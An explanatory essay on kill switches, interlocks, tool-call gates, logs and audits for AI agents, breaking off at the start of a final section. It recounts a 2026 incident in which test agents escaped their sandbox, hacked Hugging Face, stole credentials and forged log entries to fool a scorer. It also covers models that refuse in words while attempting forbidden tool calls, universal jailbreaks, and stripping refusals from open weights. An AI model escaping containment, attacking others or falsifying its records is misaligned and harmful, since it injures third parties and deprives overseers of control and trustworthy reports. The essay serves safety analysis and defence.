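# Kill switches and hardware interlocks for AI systems, compared with logs and audits

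## What blocking, stopping and recording each do

A kill switch stops a running system, either on command or on a trigger. An interlock prevents an action until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not heat until its door is closed. Railways and factories relied on such devices long before computers, and software companies now build versions of them for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools rather than only writing text. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

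Companies that run agents also keep logs, which record what a system does as it runs. An audit is a later examination of records and systems by someone other than the person operating them at the time. Much of logging's appeal is that it doesn't interfere with anyone's work. A block sometimes produces a false stop, meaning it prevents a harmless action, which wastes time and frustrates people. Replacing blocks with good records would therefore be convenient, if there are any harms for which records are enough.

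### From the signal box to the factory floor

John Saxby patented a mechanical interlocking system in 1856 that linked a railway's signals to its points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. With such a system, a signalman cannot show a train a clear signal until the points are set for a safe route. Britain required interlocking by law in the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, after the Armagh rail disaster that year.

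Railways began using automatic records in the same period. By 1865 William Robert Sykes had introduced a device that recorded which signals railwaymen had sent and received along the line. Sykes is better known for his "lock and block" interlocking system. His recorder could show afterwards that someone had sent a wrong signal, but it took an interlock to prevent one.

Factory machinery has both interlocks and kill switches, known as emergency stops. An interlocked guard keeps a saw or press from running while the guard is open. The guard comes first because it works even when nobody is watching, while an emergency stop depends on a person recognising the danger and pressing it. The international standards body ISO (1996) says that emergency stops must not substitute for safeguarding measures and should serve as a backup. Bumpus and O’Donovan, two safety consultants, also describe the emergency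 stop as a last line of defence.

### One deletion, five controls

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that maintains its customer database. During a routine clean-up, the agent hits an error, decides to clear it by deleting the customer records, and prepares the tool call to do so.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, might stop the call before it leaves the model. Uchibeke (2026) points out in *Before the Tool Call* that such training changes how a model tends to behave but doesn't guarantee any single output. Refusal also fits the retailer's case poorly, because nobody made a harmful request and the deletion came up as a repair.

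A gate is a software interlock outside the model, which a tool call must pass before it runs. In Uchibeke's design, the call waits while a program checks that the agent holds a valid credential, that the credential covers this kind of action, and that a written policy exists for it. The program then compares the details of the call with fixed limits, such as a maximum payment. If any step fails, the program denies the call, and no AI model takes part in the decision. The median check took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 runs. For the retailer, a rule against bulk deletion would be enough to block the call and keep the records in place.

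Uchibeke also tested the gate by offering attackers a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attempts to talk the model into misbehaving succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive one, a comparable group of attackers made 879 attempts and none succeeded. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which has an interest in the design. A gate that denied every call would also stop every attack, so readers need to know how many harmless calls the restrictive policy blocked.

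What a gate can block also depends on where it is placed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares gates that inspect the tool call with gates closer to the data, which determine exactly which object an operation will touch. Gates near the data can cover routes that a check on tool calls may miss. The retailer might reasonably want both kinds.

If the call runs anyway, a kill switch can still halt the agent, either when an employee sees records vanishing and uses it or when an automatic trigger detects the burst of deletions. This saves only the records the agent has not yet deleted. The retailer can recover the others only if the deletion was a reversible action, meaning that somebody with the authority and means can fully restore the earlier state. If not, it may be a compensable action, meaning that nobody can exactly undo it but the retailer can make good its effects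 within accepted limits.

The log records each deletion, which helps whoever has to rebuild the database. A program that reads the log as it grows can also trigger the kill switch, but if nobody reads the log until Monday, it can't prevent any deletions before then. After that, an auditor may find that the agent had far more access than its job needed, and the retailer may then cut that access, which protects other records from later deletion.

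| Control | When it acts | Where it sits | What becomes of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Before | In the model | The model never makes the call |
| Gate | Before | In software around the model | The call does not run |
| Kill switch | During | In surrounding software or in hardware | The rest of it does not happen |
| Log | During, for use during or afterwards | In surrounding software | It happens, and the details survive |
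| Audit | After | With people outside daily operation | It happens, and someone finds out why |

Refusal and the gate are both preventive controls, which stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Hardware can provide several kinds of control. A switch that cuts power to a server is a hardware kill switch. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its enclosure that reports or limits how the chip is used, so it can record use, block it, or do both.

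When a control is moved out of the model and into a separate gate, an attacker who misleads the model does not thereby change the gate. But the gate works from less information than the model does. It checks the call against the policy, so it will pass a deletion that the policy permits even if that deletion ruins the business. Uchibeke lists harmful side effects of permitted actions among the things the design does not defend against.

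An ordinary log would not show the retailer's auditor whether there was a gate or whether it was on. A safety-stack record would, because it lists which safeguards were running and what each decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gate that records every decision, whether or not the action goes ahead. The gate can allow a call, deny it, or send it to a human for review, in which case the human's decision is recorded beside the agent's proposal. An entry showing that the gate allowed the deletion would point the auditor to a bad policy. If there is no entry, either the gate was off or the call never went through it.

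Such a record isn't very useful unless an auditor can check it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a gate's rules must always give the same answer to the same inputs, because otherwise nobody can replay a decision and confirm it. Using a second AI model to judge the first, which the paper describes as fashionable, does not meet that condition by itself.

### The timing condition

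Whether a kill switch is any use comes down to a race. Halting a system after a harmful act has begun prevents the harm only if

**time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time to harm**

Suppose the retailer's staff need 10 minutes to notice that something is wrong, 5 to decide that it is a fault and not planned maintenance, and 1 to halt the agent. If the agent deletes everything in 9 seconds, this 16-minute response is about a hundred times too slow. Even if better monitoring cut the 10 minutes to zero, the response would still take 6 minutes. Any response that relies on a person would probably take longer than 9 seconds.

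The loss is much smaller if the agent deletes the records one by one, at a steady rate, over three days (4,320 minutes). With the same switch and the same staff, a halt after 16 minutes loses less than half of one per cent of the records. Even if the deletion starts in the evening and nobody notices for ten hours, about 14% are lost.

These figures are invented, but the 9 seconds matches a real case. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that in 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The timing comes from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, who complained that the deletion required no confirmation. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another fast deletion, of 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, apparently based on the user's own account.

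PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, recovered the database and then changed its service. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a deletion requested through Railway's programming interface used to run immediately, while one requested through its website waited 48 hours, and now both wait. Railway left the left-hand side of the timing condition unchanged and raised the time to harm from seconds to 48 hours. The 16-minute response, which was far too slow before, is now fast enough, provided that somebody notices the deletion request within two days.

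The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses this condition, which predates AI agents, as P > D + R: protection (P) must last longer than the time to detect an attack (D) plus the time to react (R). His example is a jewellery shop whose window breaks at once. The alarm takes a second and the police take at least two minutes, so the owner should ask how much a thief can take in 121 seconds. For computer networks, he advises setting P to zero because nobody knows how long their defences will hold. If detection takes 10 seconds and reaction takes 9 minutes, the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds of free access.

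Ten seconds to detect an intrusion was optimistic. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined a public database of security incidents up to 2016 and found 150 malware and hacking cases with an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days. A few very slow discoveries raise that average, and about 72% of the cases were discovered sooner, but even the quickest discovery took 10 hours. Only five entries gave an exact time for the data theft, ranging from two days to two months. From these, the paper very tentatively concludes that thieves usually finish before anyone finds out. Publicly disclosed breaches are not a fair sample of all breaches, and the data are a decade old. Still, these delays suggest that a control that depends on detection would need much faster detection to stop a theft.

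Detecting a problem also doesn't help if nobody can respond to it. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control he had done so. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort because the air force did not operate before 8.

Engineers in other fields design to the same inequality. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the car safety standard ISO 26262 requires the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state to be shorter than the time the fault takes to become a hazard. *Process Safety Time*, from the equipment users' association EEMUA, defines the chemical industry's version of that last quantity as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if no safety function acts. When a safety function includes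 a person, regulators limit how much risk reduction it can claim. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, allows one class of alarms that need an operator's response to count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which means planning for the arrangement to fail at least one time in ten.

An interlock holds each tool call until it has been checked, so it can block a harmful action before it starts, and nobody has to notice the harm in time to stop it. This works only if someone anticipated the action, such as bulk deletion, and wrote a rule against it, and if nobody has since disconnected the interlock. A kill switch requires less foresight, because an employee can halt an agent that is doing something nobody had thought to forbid. Neither device helps if the harm is both unforeseen and too fast for an employee to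 stop, which leaves only the log.

### Faults, and stops that do damage

Safeguards can fail, so designers have to choose what happens when they do. A fail-safe design leaves the system in its least dangerous state when a fault occurs. In train air brakes descended from George Westinghouse's 1869 patent, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak applies them. Similarly, current flows through an emergency stop button while the machine runs, so a broken wire stops the machine just as pressing the button would. Designers accept these false stops. Uchibeke's gate likewise denies the call if the authorisation service is down. An operator can reverse this setting during development, and the override then appears in the record.

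All this assumes that stopping is safe, which is often true. The retailer loses little if its agent sits idle for an afternoon, but a car at speed on a motorway cannot reach a safe state by switching off. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) calls systems with a safe state "fail-safe" and those without one "fail-operational", meaning they must keep working through a fault. Its examples of a safe state for a partly automated car are a completed handover to the driver and a stop in a safe location, both of which take time to reach. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a design that switches to a fallback system and slows the car down. One of the design's safety goals is that nothing should falsely deactivate the driving function, so a false stop is itself a hazard.

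Factory standards address a milder form of the problem with two kinds of emergency stop. According to Bumpus and O'Donovan, a Category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts, while a Category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it.

Stopping a software agent abruptly can also leave a task half done. If someone kills the retailer's agent after it has paid 212 of 400 suppliers, staff must work out which ones were paid before they can safely restart it. An orderly halt would let the agent finish or cancel the current payment and record where it stopped before losing its access. This takes longer, and the extra time counts toward the left-hand side of the timing condition, so an orderly halt is too slow when the harm is fast.

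## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: recorded but not stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems recorded most of what the agents did, and its staff had seen warning signs since May. But OpenAI did not begin to halt the agents until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked them out.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some searched other companies' computers for them.

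Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the records on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

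### Warnings before the attack

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July still didn't know about the board.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. They had the right explanation two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice, though perhaps the staff thought a hacking alert was normal during a hacking test.

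A week later, the agents' traffic crashed a shared internal service. Responders investigated on 5 July and found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had found and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service went online.

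By then, OpenAI's staff had read three signals and acted on one, making a repair that held only until the agents found another way out. Suspending ExploitGym until somebody understood why its agents kept attacking the service would have delayed research longer than the repair did, but it would have worked despite the weaknesses in the service that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

### From 8 to 20 July

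For the next five days, the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and discussed their plans on a new message board, but this evidence went unread. OpenAI had monitors that could read such reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking anyone.

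The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them happened on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds.

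At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped. All eleven agents that the outside investigators ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably killed them, but they don't know which. OpenAI was unaware of the attack, so its staff can't have intended this as a response. The halt seems to have been accidental, but it may have been the most effective one of the incident.

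Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 on 19 July, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and the company said so publicly a day later.

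### How late the halt came

OpenAI was far from meeting the timing condition. Measured from 00:06 on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, Hugging Face lost its first confidential data after about 76 hours. OpenAI's alert came after 276 hours, and its staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, so the response took nearly four times as long as the agents took to get the data.

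Counting from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff had two weeks to decide and halt the run. Better detection would not have helped them that day, because they had already noticed the activity and decided to let the test continue.

The decision to halt was also slow on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first halt, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the system where OpenAI stored them. They also took control of one of the machines running the sandboxed software. OpenAI took even longer to find everything it needed to stop. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it then found another version running and shut that down on 29 July.

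Hugging Face responded much faster. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained its data. In that time, the agents still downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

Some of this harm was reversible. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and OpenAI began rebuilding its own compromised systems. Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. But the agents placed some of the private data in public locations, and deleting those copies can't guarantee that nobody else has one.

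### The safeguards and their records

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August describe the safeguards it had and which of them it used on these tests. Together they form a rough safety-stack record, compiled after the event.

| Safeguard | Purpose | During the attack | What the records could show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Prevent | On, but the agents got past them | Attempts that failed and attempts that succeeded |
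| Filters for dangerous hacking requests | Prevent | Off, on purpose | That OpenAI had switched them off |
| Second model reviewing risky tool calls | Prevent | Not in use | Nothing from July, but OpenAI could run it later on stored transcripts |
| Monitor reading the agents' reasoning | Detect | Not in use on these tests | Likewise |
| Security and system monitoring | Detect | On | When each alert arrived |
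| On-call responders | Limit | Available, but unaware of the attack until after it ended | What they advised and when they acted |

OpenAI switched the filters off to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a reasonable way to run such a test, but it left the sandbox and the network limits as the main barriers between the agents and everyone else. When those failed, there was no other preventive control to stop the agents.

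The reviewing model in the table is a kind of gate that examines tool calls needing special permission, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI later ran it on transcripts from the attack and says that, in preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This is useful evidence that the gate would have recognised the danger, but weaker evidence that it would have stopped the attack, because the transcripts don't include what an agent would have done after the gate refused an action. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, the agent found another way through.

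A safety-stack record is similarly limited in what it can show about people's reasoning. An entry for 27 June could show that the alert arrived and that responders investigated it and advised against a halt. It wouldn't show whether they had misunderstood what the agents were doing or had understood it and thought the sandbox would contain them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

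Such a record could have been more useful before the tests began. It would have listed the filters as off and the reasoning monitor as absent, for a test in which agents are asked to hack. If OpenAI had made the test impossible to launch in that condition, the same information would have worked as an interlock. OpenAI has since adopted part of this idea by requiring monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

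### How far to trust the logs

The agents had a motive to falsify their logs. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All of these were small, obvious experiments. The researchers looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but good ones would be hard to spot.

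OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts the investigators received.

The investigators estimate that their transcripts are missing a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because restarts of the agents' computers erased some of it. By 19 July, agents also had enough access to OpenAI's systems to edit or delete old messages, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. An agent's log is much better evidence if it is stored where the agent can't access it.

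Someone also has to read the logs, and most of the transcripts were extremely long, often running to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people with six days on site could not read them all, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. In a second review, the model suggested that the first review may have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

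### What the records made possible

Despite these gaps, Hugging Face was able to use the records to build a timeline showing which of its systems the agents had reached. To do this, it matched logs from a computer the agents had used against logs from its own platform, and used AI models to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted.

The records also showed that the agents were OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Without records on both sides, Hugging Face might have gone months without knowing whose AI agents had attacked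 it.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers straight away and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

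Some of the repairs depended on this kind of detail. OpenAI reported the weaknesses in the shared service to its developer, JFrog, and helped test the fixes. It also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely.

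If OpenAI had suspended the test on 27 June and kept it suspended, the intrusion at Hugging Face would not have happened, and nobody would have had to reconstruct it, find the culprit or replace stolen credentials. OpenAI would still have needed the logs to learn that impossible tasks were driving the agents to keep trying to get out, but it could have read them while the agents were switched off.

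The independent investigation was possible only because OpenAI kept the transcripts and shared them, and OpenAI also set its limits. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw dated from 7 July onwards. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, commenters discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the narrow scope and to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader. One argued that an investigation on these terms should not count as independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

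Outside experts have examined what the agents did and why, but the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. This is the most important limit for comparing blocks with records, because these reports contain only OpenAI's claims about whether a particular safeguard would have stopped the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

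### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded with blocks, alarms and halts. It narrowed or removed its research computers' access to the internet and put independent layers of control around high-risk work, so that one failure should no longer let an agent escape. It also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion specifically, and also cited the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

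Of the changes, the new alarm system affects timing most directly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check a model's activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

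An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour, and 360 if the alert also takes 30 minutes. This rate is realistic, since Hugging Face's logs show about one action every 11 seconds across all agents on the busiest day.

Judging by the July dates, the half-hour rule is too slow to prevent a first theft but fast enough to prevent most of what followed. At 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board. If the alarm had sounded at the moment of the theft and responders had used their full half-hour, hundreds of agents could already have had the credentials. A pause at 05:08 would still have come 11 hours before the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come two hours before agents read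 the 956 secrets.

The new rule also makes stopping the default when people are unsure, as in a fail-safe design, although a person still has to follow it. On 27 June, responders established that the alert was real but let the test continue. If such an alert counted as severe, the new rule would require a pause unless they could show that it was false.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even a response that took an hour would have been quick enough. The outside investigators did not test this claim. OpenAI also says it used the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour in retrospective reviews. If those improvements are also in the system it now uses, that system will look better when tested on this incident than it would on a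 new one. A page would have helped only if the security team had then stopped the run, the step at which the response failed in June.

For that reason, OpenAI wants to depend less on the people it pages. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the half-hour in which people decide, along with their chance to catch a false alarm. Some of the agents in the July tests ran for several days, so a false stop could waste a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it watches. OpenAI itself would lose the work and has to supply the computing power, whereas much of the harm from stopping too late in July fell on Hugging Face.

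## Refusal training tested on actions

OpenAI's new alarms and halts act on a model from outside. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it applies wherever the model is used and needs no separate software. But developers have trained and tested refusals mostly on models' written answers, while agents cause harm through tool calls.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word fragment from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Developers teach refusal in two main ways. One is to show the model harmful requests paired with written refusals and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until such replies become more probable. The other is to have people rate the model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use the predictions as a reward. Both methods make refusal more probable,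 but they don't reduce the probability of complying to zero or add a step that checks an action before it runs.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show that the effect can vary widely between models. They trained seven small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then gave each model 296 new harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page that the model could open with a tool. After training, Mistral-Nemo-12B opened the page for about 28% of these requests, a drop of 61.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B opened it for about 51%, a drop of only 19.6 points. Both still opened pages for nearly all harmless requests, but two other models stopped opening pages even for those, which made them useless for the job. Nawal and colleagues trained each model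 only once and call the experiment a pilot.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, and every attempt is independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance that the model refuses all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

**1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%**

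A model that refuses 99.9% of the time has a better than 50% chance of failing at least once in 693 attempts, and a 63% chance in 1,000. If it refuses 99.99% of the time, the chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts falls to 9.5%, but it rises to 63% in 10,000.

Real attempts are not independent, because repeats of one request share the same model and the same words. In an extreme case, suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success. Picking a new wording at random each time raises that chance to 63%, the same as for independent attempts, and the attacker can then reuse any wording that works. Attackers can also learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt, which this example leaves out.

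Accidents can cluster for the same reason, even when the average failure rate is low. If the retailer ran 1,000 copies of its database agent and they all hit the same error, they might all try to fix it with the same deletion.

### Determined misuse and public weights

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by trying to defeat them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal one works across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Seven hours of work would put off a casual user but probably not a criminal group. Companies had also added real-time monitoring and other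 safeguards over this period, so refusal training alone may not account for the improvement.

Protection also varied widely. Biological misuse was among the best-defended areas, but basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

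AISI's evidence covers only models released by October 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates a Chinese model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software. Only the questions stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, so the model may have been responding to how a request was worded.

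According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Refusal can evidently be strong in practice. But SaferAI was doing safety research, so these were false stops from its point of view.

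GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run a copy. AISI found that people can cheaply remove trained-in refusal from such models and switch off any monitors that came with them. The developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the developer can't recall the weights either, so releasing them is irreversible. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer and log what that customer did, but someone running a private copy controls both the off-switch and the log. For this reason, CAISI treats its GLM-5.2 results, which came only from attempts to get the model to comply through prompts, as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

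### Refusing in words while acting

CAISI's questions and tasks differed in tone as well as in whether the model had to act, so they can't show which difference mattered. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored each model's words and actions in the same conversation. In February 2026 they gave six models mock tools that returned invented records in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, a user asked for something forbidden in seven scenarios, five of which used known jailbreak techniques, and for permitted data in two more.

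The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user arrives. The neutral version only told the model to use its tools to help. A safety-reinforced version told it to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain itself if it had to decline. A third version encouraged it to call tools proactively. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs across these three prompts, two wordings of each scenario, three settings for an outside gate and three repeats.

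A fixed program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions and counted attempts even if the gate blocked them. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs with permitted requests, and most of the flagged runs came from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. A second check counted the model's final reply as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase and none of the personal data planted in the invented records. A GAP case is a run in which the model attempted a forbidden call and its final reply counted as a refusal.

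Under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 of about 4,500 runs (nearly 5%) were still GAP cases, and all six models produced some. Nearly half were in law, where talk of privilege and confidentiality often prompted a written refusal. The problem was much worse when the prompt encouraged tool use. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final replies, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. Nawal and colleagues found a similar split in their small models, which wrote a refusal alongside about a third of their harmful calls.

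In some GAP cases, the late refusal may still prevent some harm. A model might open a file, see that it is confidential and decline to pass it on, which keeps the data from the user. But if the forbidden call deletes a file or sends a payment, the refusal comes too late. An auditor who read only the agents' final replies would count all 219 cases as successes, so the auditor also needs the log of tool calls.

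The system prompt had a large effect on how often models attempted a forbidden call at all:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

*Share of runs with a forbidden request in which the model attempted no forbidden call.*

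The gap between a model's best and worst prompts ranged from 21 points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. A company that tests an agent under one prompt and later adds a line urging it to be more proactive could therefore make the agent much less safe. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek made fewer calls of every kind when the prompt encouraged them.

Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools. Claude made no tool call in 74% of the neutral runs, and in runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. But these runs all contained forbidden requests, so making no call is often what a well-trained model should do. The comparison doesn't show whether Claude used good judgement or was generally reluctant to use tools.

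### What the gate changed

The three gate settings allow a nearly direct comparison of blocking and logging. In the first, no gate ran. In the second, the gate logged forbidden tool calls and let them through. In the third, it blocked them and removed personal data from what the tools returned.

Logging alone did not detectably change how often models attempted forbidden calls, which is unsurprising because nobody had told them about it. Blocking reduced leaks, meaning runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and then put planted personal data in its reply. Under the neutral prompt, leaks fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

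Models attempted forbidden calls about as often with a blocking gate as with no gate. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the gate stops forbidden calls but doesn't detectably deter models from attempting them, though they caution that their samples could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. A larger sample would not settle the question, because a model discovered the gate only when it denied a call, after the study had already counted the forbidden attempt. A better test would count further attempts after the first denial, or tell the model about the gate in advance.

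In Cartagena and Teixeira's early observations, some models stop after a denial, while others try different tools. A few report finishing a task that the gate blocked, which is another reason to keep the gate's own record.

A model that expects a gate may also become less careful. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning, then tried to read four passwords and access keys anyway. It had decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The gate blocked the calls, which would have gone through if the company had relied only on the model's refusal.

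### Why refusal may not reach the tool call

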